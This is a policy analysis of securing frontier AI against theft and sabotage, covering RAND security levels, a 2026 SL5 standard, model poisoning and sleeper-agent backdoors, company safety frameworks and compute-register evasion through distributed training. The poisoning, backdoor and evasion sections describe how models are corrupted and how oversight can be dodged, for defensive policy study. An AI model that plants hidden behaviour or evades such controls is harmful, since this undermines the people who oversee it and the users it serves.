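For physical security, SL3 requires at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints between any public space and the servers, frequent patrols for intruders, and a search for unauthorised devices about once a month. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room after about two days, but a monthly search could have left it there for weeks. SL4 bans phones and laptops near the protected machines, and even two people together need further approval to reach them. SL5 requires armed guards, bars anyone from working on the system alone, and has inspectors look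 for drill holes and swapped cables about once a week.

### How the demands grow from SL3 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures below it. The table shows other ways in which the requirements grow.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but more access | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |
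| Where the weights sit | A few managed locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that nobody has yet built |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | No new figure |
| Testing | Outside experts attack the system using employee credentials | Testers have experience of foreign intelligence services; software keeps trying to send weights out | A dedicated team searches for unknown software flaws |

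A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others fail. The number of layers doubles from two to four to eight, which suggests a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, like much of the scale. RAND asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, placed the matching defence at the lowest level where it would be needed, and adjusted the lists after further consultation. It found real examples of most of the attacks but did not test whether companies that adopt the SL3 measures lose fewer models.

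Some individual measures have better support. If the hardware works, the effect of a data cap can be calculated, and laboratories can test encryption devices against published standards. The specific numbers, such as 20 people or 5% a year, have no such basis, and RAND called for more research on the 5%. The SL3 list even includes honeypots, which many of its experts believed to be ineffective. Honeypots are decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it.

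### The 2026 standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The SL5 Task Force wrote it with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, nearly all adapted from the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The largest families are communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chains, with nine.

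The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing starts, buildings need shielding in their walls to stop radio signals leaking out, and companies need time to build a vetting programme. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029, which is possible only if they start on the slow parts early. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that hosts the project, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

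The design has one protected zone inside another. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks and is where most research happens. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models devise run in the outer zone, away from the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits its outgoing data. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. These restrictions may make it impractical to spread one training run across several sites, and the task force has asked for ideas on how to avoid this problem.

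*SL5 Standard for AI Security* also sorts staff into five tiers. Staff in the top tier, the custodians of the weights, accept restrictions on where they can work after they leave, and at least one of them must take part in any operation on the weights. The company rescreens them every 13 months, rather than every six as RAND suggests for SL3, but monitors them intensively in between. The task force doubts that this is enough. Companies can use only records that private employers may legally see, and the task force questions whether intensive monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

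The draft is broader than RAND's scale because it covers algorithmic insights and sabotage as well as the theft of weights. It treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to them for a later version. It also leaves the size of the data cap undecided. It lets a company's own security chief certify that a building meets the requirements, but leaves open whether self-certification provides any real assurance.

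### Controls against sabotage

A cap on outgoing data does not stop a saboteur, who needs to bring something in or change what is already there. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviour in models using 250 malicious documents. At 10 kilobytes each, these documents would total 2.5 megabytes. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day on incoming data would let them through in less than four minutes, and training needs far more incoming data than that limit allows. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. This is plausible but goes well beyond the experiment, which used models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

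Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that make a model worse from attacks that make it serve someone else. A company can often detect a weaker model by measuring its performance, and can detect a political slant fairly easily. A backdoor, such as the hidden behaviour in the "sleeper agent" models, is harder to find because testers do not know what triggers it. The most worrying case is a secret loyalty, where a model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable of this, but that later ones might soon be.

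One defence is to audit the training data by filtering it for malicious content and recording where each part came from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. The company also records which version of the filter checked which data, so it can recheck the data when filters improve. The task force admits that the best available filters are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Screening incoming data also does not stop an employee from adding or altering data inside the company.

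To guard against sabotage, a company needs records of who changed what. Two-person approval and tamper-proof logs help against sabotage as much as against theft, provided they cover training data and training code as well as the weights. At SL3, RAND also asks companies to keep a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and to compare the running software with it frequently. The comparison uses hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. RAND suggests using the same method to check the integrity of the whole system.

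A hash can show that a finished model has not changed since someone approved it, but not that the model was clean when it was approved, because training constantly changes the weights and there is no correct version to compare them with. Checkpoints, the snapshots engineers save during training so they can restart after a failure, need particular care because someone who alters one can corrupt everything trained from it. FAI found that existing standards do not adequately cover who may access checkpoints or how to verify them.

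The company also needs to check the model itself. Testers can look for suspicious answers or examine the weights for signs of planted behaviour. It makes sense to use testers from outside the training team, since a saboteur on that team could influence the result. Banerjee and Aarne would also monitor the model while it is in use, which can block harmful actions even if nobody is sure the model is clean. They consider all of these defences seriously underdeveloped. They propose that American intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and that private security firms try to poison frontier models, which would provide some of the missing evidence about what works.

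### Why insights are harder to protect

A limit on data leaving a training cluster would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took documents from Google. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the study of model weights, lists 44 ways of stealing insights. Six are new, including drawing an employee into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and approaching former employees.

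Locking down code gives an insight only partial protection, because the same insight can also be in documents and people's heads. Even the most valuable insights can be simple. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Theft of algorithms is a serious risk because better algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

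The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and device only the information the work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attackers as RAND's security levels for model weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

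These restrictions probably hinder research more than the equivalent ones for weights. A company can restrict access to a file without much effect on how its researchers talk to each other, but protecting ideas means limiting the conversations that help produce new ones. A company might therefore reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. Whatever level it chooses, the compartments have to apply to software too, because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show employees something they don't have permission to see.

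The insight levels rest even more heavily on expert judgement than the levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. The specialists rated each attack as feasible or not and each defence as adequate or not. The researchers combined these ratings into scores and adjusted the levels where defences seemed too weak for the attacks. Nobody has tested the resulting packages of measures in a working company. The ratings still give a reason to start with the basics, because the specialists thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

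## Would companies secure themselves well enough without regulation?

People who want the government to regulate AI companies' security often start from a break-in or a leak. Getting from an incident to regulation takes five separate premises:

1. Security failures happen at frontier developers.
2. Much of the harm from a serious failure falls on people outside the company.
3. Companies therefore spend less on security than the total risk justifies.
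4. Security requirements would raise the level of protection.
5. The gain would exceed the cost, including any slowdown in research.

An incident shows only that failures happen, not that the company spent too little on security. Perfect security would cost more than it saved, so a company that spends a sensible amount will still suffer an occasional breach. An incident also doesn't show that a legal requirement would have prevented it, or who would bear the harm from a worse one. Google itself was the main victim of Linwei Ding's thefts. Hugging Face was an outside victim, but its modest losses are a poor guide to the harm that might follow the theft of a frontier model's weights.

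Experience so far provides little evidence about who would be hurt. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), contrasts AI with nuclear energy and electric power. It found little precedent for a private AI company's security lapse causing serious harm to society, and concluded that the choice of policy may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk.

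### How much security is worth buying

The best-known economic model of security spending dates from 2002, when Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. The model starts with the loss L that a breach would cause and the probability v of a breach if the company spends nothing extra. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to S. The company's net benefit is then:

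(v − S) × L − z

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, the company should keep spending on security until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Any further spending would cost more than the expected losses it prevented.

A simple formula for the risk is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending is then z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

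The figures below are hypothetical. Let v = 0.2 and a = 0.05, with all sums in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing on security has a 20% chance of a breach, and the first $20 million it spends halves that chance.

| Loss from a breach | Value of avL | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | $43 million | 6.3% |
| $10 billion | 100 | $180 million | 2% |

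Now suppose that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A company that counts only its own loss spends $43 million on security, although $180 million would be best for society. The extra $137 million would cut the expected total loss from $632 million to $200 million, a net gain of about $296 million. Economists call the outsiders' share of the loss an externality. The company is acting rationally, because it would pay for the extra security and other people would get most of the benefit.

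Even if 50 companies each spent the higher amount, $180 million, one of them would suffer a breach on average. A single breach is therefore weak evidence that a company spent too little.

In the model, a loss ten times as large also justifies only about four times the spending, because each extra dollar buys less protection. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of formulas, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the example, that ceiling is $74 million for the smaller loss and $736 million for the larger one. The best spending can be higher under other formulas, or in versions of the model where the attacker reacts to the defences.

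The $9 billion is an assumption, however, so the model shows only how far a company would underspend if outsiders bore most of the loss.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

The weights may be a frontier developer's most valuable asset. Its lead over competitors depends on them, and a public theft would embarrass it in front of customers and investors. If the company's own loss in the example were $10 billion, it would spend $180 million without being required to.

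If outsiders still lost another $10 billion, the best amount to spend on security would be $263 million, which would reduce the risk from 2% to 1.4%. But the net gain from raising spending to that level would be only $34 million, and the cost of running a compliance regime could easily use that up. The case for regulation therefore depends on how large the harm to outsiders is compared with the company's own loss.

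Frontier developers also have the money and technical expertise to protect themselves, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, and their engineers know their systems better than an inspector would. The members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told Congress that the forum had set up a channel for sharing threat information and allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) declined to argue for or against particular policies, but maintained that established practices such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring already provide a base for securing frontier AI.

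OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face breach is probably the best recent evidence that companies would secure themselves well enough without regulation. In August 2026 the company tightened its models' network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to attack OpenAI's defences.

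Regulation could also do harm. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards may favour rich companies over small ones, and may slow American developers while competitors in China face no similar rules. If frontier developers would have taken most of the required measures anyway, regulation would risk these harms for little extra protection.

This argument is serious, but part of it equates the value of the weights with the company's loss from a theft. Because the company keeps the original, it might lose no customers even if a spy agency used the stolen copy to break into hospitals or power stations. Lawsuits could make the company take more of that harm into account, but the victims might never learn that a stolen model was involved.

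Companies' security incentives therefore depend on the asset and the attacker. Companies probably have the strongest incentive to protect algorithmic insights that a commercial rival could use to catch up, and to prevent sabotage that visibly ruins an expensive training run. They have less incentive to protect weights that an attacker wants to use against other people, or to prevent sabotage that leaves a model working well for the company but gives it a hidden behaviour that harms users.

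Reputation has a similar limit, because a failure hurts a company's reputation only if people hear about it. OpenAI made its changes after a breach that Hugging Face had already announced. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, so the company faced no public pressure over it during that time. If a company never notices a theft, it faces no pressure over it at all.

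### What the companies have promised

Since 2023 the leading developers have published frameworks listing the protections they will adopt as their models become more capable. These frameworks partly test both sides' arguments, though promises are easier to observe than security. They are also not clear evidence of what companies would do without regulation. Anthropic (2026) noted that California, New York and the European Union had started to require such frameworks, and OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit the new laws.

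Some promises have become stronger. Google DeepMind did not recommend a security level for each dangerous capability until February 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The extra measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. The framework recommends Security Level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and Security Level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI.

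OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for security measures to prevent the theft of high-risk models. In the April 2025 revision, the company promised to have safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the higher "Critical" level. That gap became urgent on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this level, for its hacking abilities. The company had begun another rewrite of the framework two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

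Anthropic has weakened its promises most visibly, partly because it had promised the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the company's more dangerous models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was putting the standard into effect for the first time.

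Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people getting unrestricted help with biological or chemical weapons, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for everyone than from a theft by one of a few employees. This is reasonable for that danger, but it doesn't cover an employee who sells the weights to a government. Easing a standard just before it applies will also look convenient, whatever the reason.

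In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, and SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The company also took on new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and getting outside review of some of those reports.

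Anthropic described its new security goals as public targets, not hard commitments. One was to list the components of a network isolated from the outside world and estimate its cost. The company moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on more general security improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had not concentrated on the matching physical security, and it added new goals for the physical security of its data centres. A voluntary target can evidently produce real work, but the company decides when to postpone it and whether it has met it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the same complaint about the company's promise to argue that its models are safe: "They decide what is a good argument."

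All three companies also make some of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

| Company | How rivals' conduct affects the promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will delay a model that can automate AI research until it can show that the risk is contained, if it has a clear lead. If all its competitors have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. |
| Google | It can accept less than the recommended security if its protections match or exceed those on similar models elsewhere. |
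| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. |

Anthropic's conditions are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) reported OpenAI's. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances too, but neither of the conditions under which it promises to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Google's clause has a different weakness, because if every developer used it, they could all stay at the same low level.

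These changes partly support the claim that companies will underspend on security, but they don't prove it. A company can drop a promise and still improve its security, as Anthropic seems to have done. The changes do show that a government can't assume today's voluntary frameworks will last.

### What insiders told Gladstone AI

Published frameworks contain little information about daily habits. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, spoke to people inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation with the State Department. According to the Washington Times (2024), the firm's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, said they had found that staff took laptops to coffee shops to work on AI research and that some people ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris said security was "far lower" at smaller companies.

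According to one account, a security official at an AI company told a colleague that Chinese theft was not a concern, because no Chinese model had appeared that matched the company's own. That doesn't rule out theft, because a spy agency has good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and a developer that stole only insights could build a model that looked quite different.

If the story is accurate, the company was underestimating the danger to itself, a problem that externalities don't explain. In the illustrative model, a company with $1 billion at stake will spend nothing on security if it puts its unprotected risk at 2% when it is really 20%. Better information about attackers might correct this mistake without any security requirement.

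The interviews are weak evidence, though. Gladstone would not say which companies had which problems, to protect its sources, so nobody could check the claims or respond to them in detail. Edouard Harris heard the story about the security official second-hand. He also claimed that thieves were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis", but the article gives no example. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. The article also reports, in Google DeepMind's favour, that the company had told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it.

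The interviews are also more than two years old, and all three companies have since changed their security. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security, but this is not independent support for the Gladstone findings, because their source is a March 2024 Time article about Gladstone's report.

### The pressure of competition

Mitch and colleagues argue that a company in a race may see security as an expensive constraint that slows development. A company that believes its rivals aren't investing in security has even less reason to do so itself. Gladstone's founders heard a similar argument about national competition from staff, who said that taking time over security would let China catch up. Edouard Harris called this an illusion, because a lead is worthless if the other side can steal it.

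Delay can matter more than the security budget. Suppose every dollar spent on security costs the company another dollar in lost time. With $1 billion at stake, the company's best level of security spending in the example falls from $43 million to $25 million, and the remaining risk rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. Some of that lost time is a real cost to society because useful products arrive later. But the company counts the full cost of delay against security, including any sales that just move to a competitor.

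In its framework, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but still recommends only Security Level 2+. It reasons that society could adapt and automated defences could help after a theft, so the "costs to innovation" of higher security are probably not justified. That may be the right balance, but Google is deciding how much risk other people should bear, and it would pay much of the cost of higher security itself.

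Competition can also encourage security. A company that is ahead loses more from a theft than one that is behind, and business customers may prefer a supplier that can show it is secure. Competition works best when customers can compare suppliers' security, which is hard at present. Mitch and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks differed in how they tested models, when they called for more protection, and which security standards they cited. Other developers said less about their security or doubted that their systems needed much.

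The companies' own statements are perhaps the strongest evidence that competition is a problem. Google writes that the "safety and security of frontier AI models is a global public good", and that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers, without unnecessary burdens on smaller companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

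A large developer may have selfish reasons to welcome rules, since it can afford them more easily than a new competitor can and may hope to influence their content. Even so, companies that face market incentives have asked for rules as well, which is a problem for the argument that those incentives are enough. The companies haven't shown that a requirement would work or be worth its cost, and evidence from other industries bears more directly on those questions.

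### When the attacker is a state

Another argument for government involvement is that even a company that took full account of the harm to outsiders might be unable to stop a leading intelligence agency on its own. RAND expected that companies would need government help to reach SL5. A private company can't run spies abroad to learn who plans to attack it, or search government records for a job applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service.

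In such a case, a reasonable company may buy little protection. Gordon and Loeb found that a company should not necessarily concentrate its spending on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much for the benefit. A rule that ordered the company to defeat the attacker anyway would expose it to penalties without making it any more able to comply.

This argument may therefore support government help rather than rules. Mitch and colleagues describe this option after 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Agencies would share intelligence about attackers, help write security standards, and give developers access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. Companies could decline this help. Meserole's testimony adds a cheaper form of help, clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under competition and export-control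 law, and on whether the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

Mitch and colleagues gave this option their lowest rating for the security it would achieve, and expected adoption to be uneven. These are judgements, but the illustrative model gives a similar result. Suppose government help doubles the effect of every dollar spent, so that a rises from 0.05 to 0.1. A company with $1 billion at stake then cuts its spending from $43 million to $35 million, and its risk falls from 6.3% to 4.5%. Everyone is better off, but the company has used part of the help to save money instead of reducing risk further. If the total loss would be $10 billion, it would now be worth spending $131 million to bring the risk down to 1.4%.

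Government help and regulation also address different security failures. Developers can limit a contractor's access or delete unused credentials without an intelligence agency's help, and even a state attacker will use an easy way in. If companies neglect these measures because they don't count the harm to outsiders, intelligence briefings will do little to change that. Stricter rules on the same measures will add cost without much protection if companies already take them and still can't stop a state.

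## What would it mean to treat a large training cluster as a controlled asset?

Governments already control some equipment because of what people can make with it. Treating a large training cluster the same way can mean anything from listing it in a register to requiring a licence that the owner can lose.

### Why hardware attracts regulators

Governments can detect AI hardware, withhold it and count it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes these abilities as the basis for compute governance, since data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control this way.

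The largest clusters are the easiest to detect because they use so much electricity. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1 kilowatt, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 100 megawatts, nearly 700 times as much. Utilities meter that power, satellites can photograph the buildings, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. But none of this shows what the machines are doing. Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method.

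A government can withhold advanced chips because few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Ansari expects this control to weaken as more countries learn to make the chips.

Counting relies on a simple estimate of the size of a training run:

total FLOP = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each token takes about 2N operations to pass through the model and another 4N to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The total is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but a company can calculate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards.

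A law could attach several duties to a cluster, separately or together. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner tells the government where the cluster is and how large it is | It doesn't show what the cluster is doing |
| Reporting a training run | The developer declares runs above a certain size | The government relies on the developer's own count |
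| Site security | The operator protects the building, the network and staff access | Someone has to check |
| Customer identification | Cloud companies find out who is renting their chips | Customers can split their orders |
| Checks built into chips | Chips report their location or their work, or stop without permission | Most of it needs new hardware |
| Licensing | The owner needs permission to buy, build or operate | Delay, and officials need expertise |
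| International inspection | The owner admits foreign inspectors | It needs a treaty and may expose secrets |

### Registering clusters and reporting training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the two lightest duties. Developers had to tell the government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, and disclose how they handled cybersecurity and other risks. The order also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second whose machines were connected by fast links. Ansari gives the minimum link speed as 100 gigabits per second. Rahman (2026) gives 300 in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which describes the order together with the proposed rule for implementing it.

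A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so about 100,000 of them reach the cluster threshold. Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, 40% of the theoretical maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. At that rate, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size would stay below the threshold for the register, but its owner would still have to report the same training run, which would take 58 days.

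Companies have since outgrown these numbers. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that SpaceXAI was approaching 1.44 million AI chips. If each chip performed only 10^15 operations per second, and all of them could work on one model at 40% utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in two days.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that a government can run such a reporting system, but points out that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate or complete if a developer had something to hide. The European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, also relies on developers' own figures.

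### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 will miss it.

Developers also spend more on computing each year, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable. Rahman cites a 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI of more than 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP. A regulator will miss more of the efficient models if it raises the threshold to spare ordinary ones, and will have more paperwork to review if it lowers the threshold.

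An American export rule of January 2025 was meant to solve part of this problem by exempting any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model. The exemption avoids guarding a model when anyone can download an equivalent, but it can only raise the threshold. The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it. Otherwise, a company could distil a large model into a small one and report only the small one.

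A training threshold also ignores the computing power a company uses to run the model for users. Developers can get better answers by running a model longer on each question, and Rahman notes that this can make up for a smaller training run. A cluster threshold handles this better because it is based on the machines' capacity, whatever they are used for.

But a thief who only wants to run a stolen model could stay below a cluster threshold. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each. Even at a tenth of their maximum speed, they could process about 800 tokens a second. No practical register of training clusters would include a machine that small.

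### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid a register by splitting its chips among many small sites, though some companies already have a legitimate reason to use several. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that power and cooling limits were driving the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect different regions. A register that treats each building separately would therefore undercount the chips in clusters split for practical reasons, as well as those split to avoid registration.

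Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. A family of methods called DiLoCo greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, modelled how far this method could scale over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

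The analysis uses the strictest register in the literature, from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman's evader keeps every site below that limit and trains for up to about two years. The value of the result is:

effective FLOP = operations performed × η × χ

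The first fraction, η, accounts for what the developer loses by compressing data and averaging copies that have drifted apart. The second, χ, accounts for what the developer loses because limited memory at each site forces it to train too small a model for too long. The table shows the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for passing each threshold after applying η.

| Threshold | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Effective FLOP |
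|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The lower thresholds look easy to evade, since any sizeable company can afford 32 chips in two buildings. Evading the 10^26-operation threshold would be much harder. The evader would have to buy about 75,000 chips, hide them in more than 4,700 places, and perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to get a model equivalent to one trained with a fifth of the threshold compute. In one building at 40% utilization, the same chips would pass the threshold in 38 days.

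The evidence is also much better for the lower compute thresholds in the table. The largest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the first threshold and 1/200 of the last. Rahman's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. The analysis also assumes that the evader has plenty of fresh training data and that every site finishes its work on time. Other assumptions were pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did better than some of them.

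Rahman proposes adding a memory limit to the register. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but over three times the memory (4,000 gigabytes), so an evader can train a larger model at each site. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). (One sentence in the paper gives the memory limit as 4,000 gigabytes, but the recommendation and the comparison with 16 H100s both give 1,280.) Rahman estimates that the limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP by roughly half.

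The paper calls the burden on everyone else minimal, which is optimistic. By the figures in its own hardware list, just eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips are enough to exceed both the computing and memory limits. A register with limits this low would soon include many universities and ordinary businesses, and officials would have to find the few entries that matter.

Watching internet traffic wouldn't help much, because each site could use less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home connection. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips from the factory, auditing large purchases and rewarding informants. Thousands of hidden sites need a large staff to install and maintain them, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but not against states, whose staff are mostly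 out of reach.

Frontier developers have little reason to hide their clusters now, so this kind of evasion matters more for a foreign state or company that has stolen algorithmic insights and wants to use them. Splitting up a cluster also makes it harder to secure, because every extra site needs guards, locks and trusted staff. A badly chosen size limit could therefore encourage developers to split their clusters and make their models easier to steal.

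### Security conditions in the diffusion rule

The US government came closest to combining cluster controls with security requirements in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

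Under the rule, companies from 18 allied countries and territories could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Buyers in most other countries shared a national quota for 2025 to 2027. A company that wanted many more chips could become a "validated end user" by agreeing to security measures that the government could verify. The rule left existing restrictions on China in place.

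The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* listed the subjects that the security measures would cover, including ownership, AI-specific cybersecurity, supply chains, personnel security and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. A data centre that wanted a large number of chips would therefore have had to meet security requirements for its own staff.

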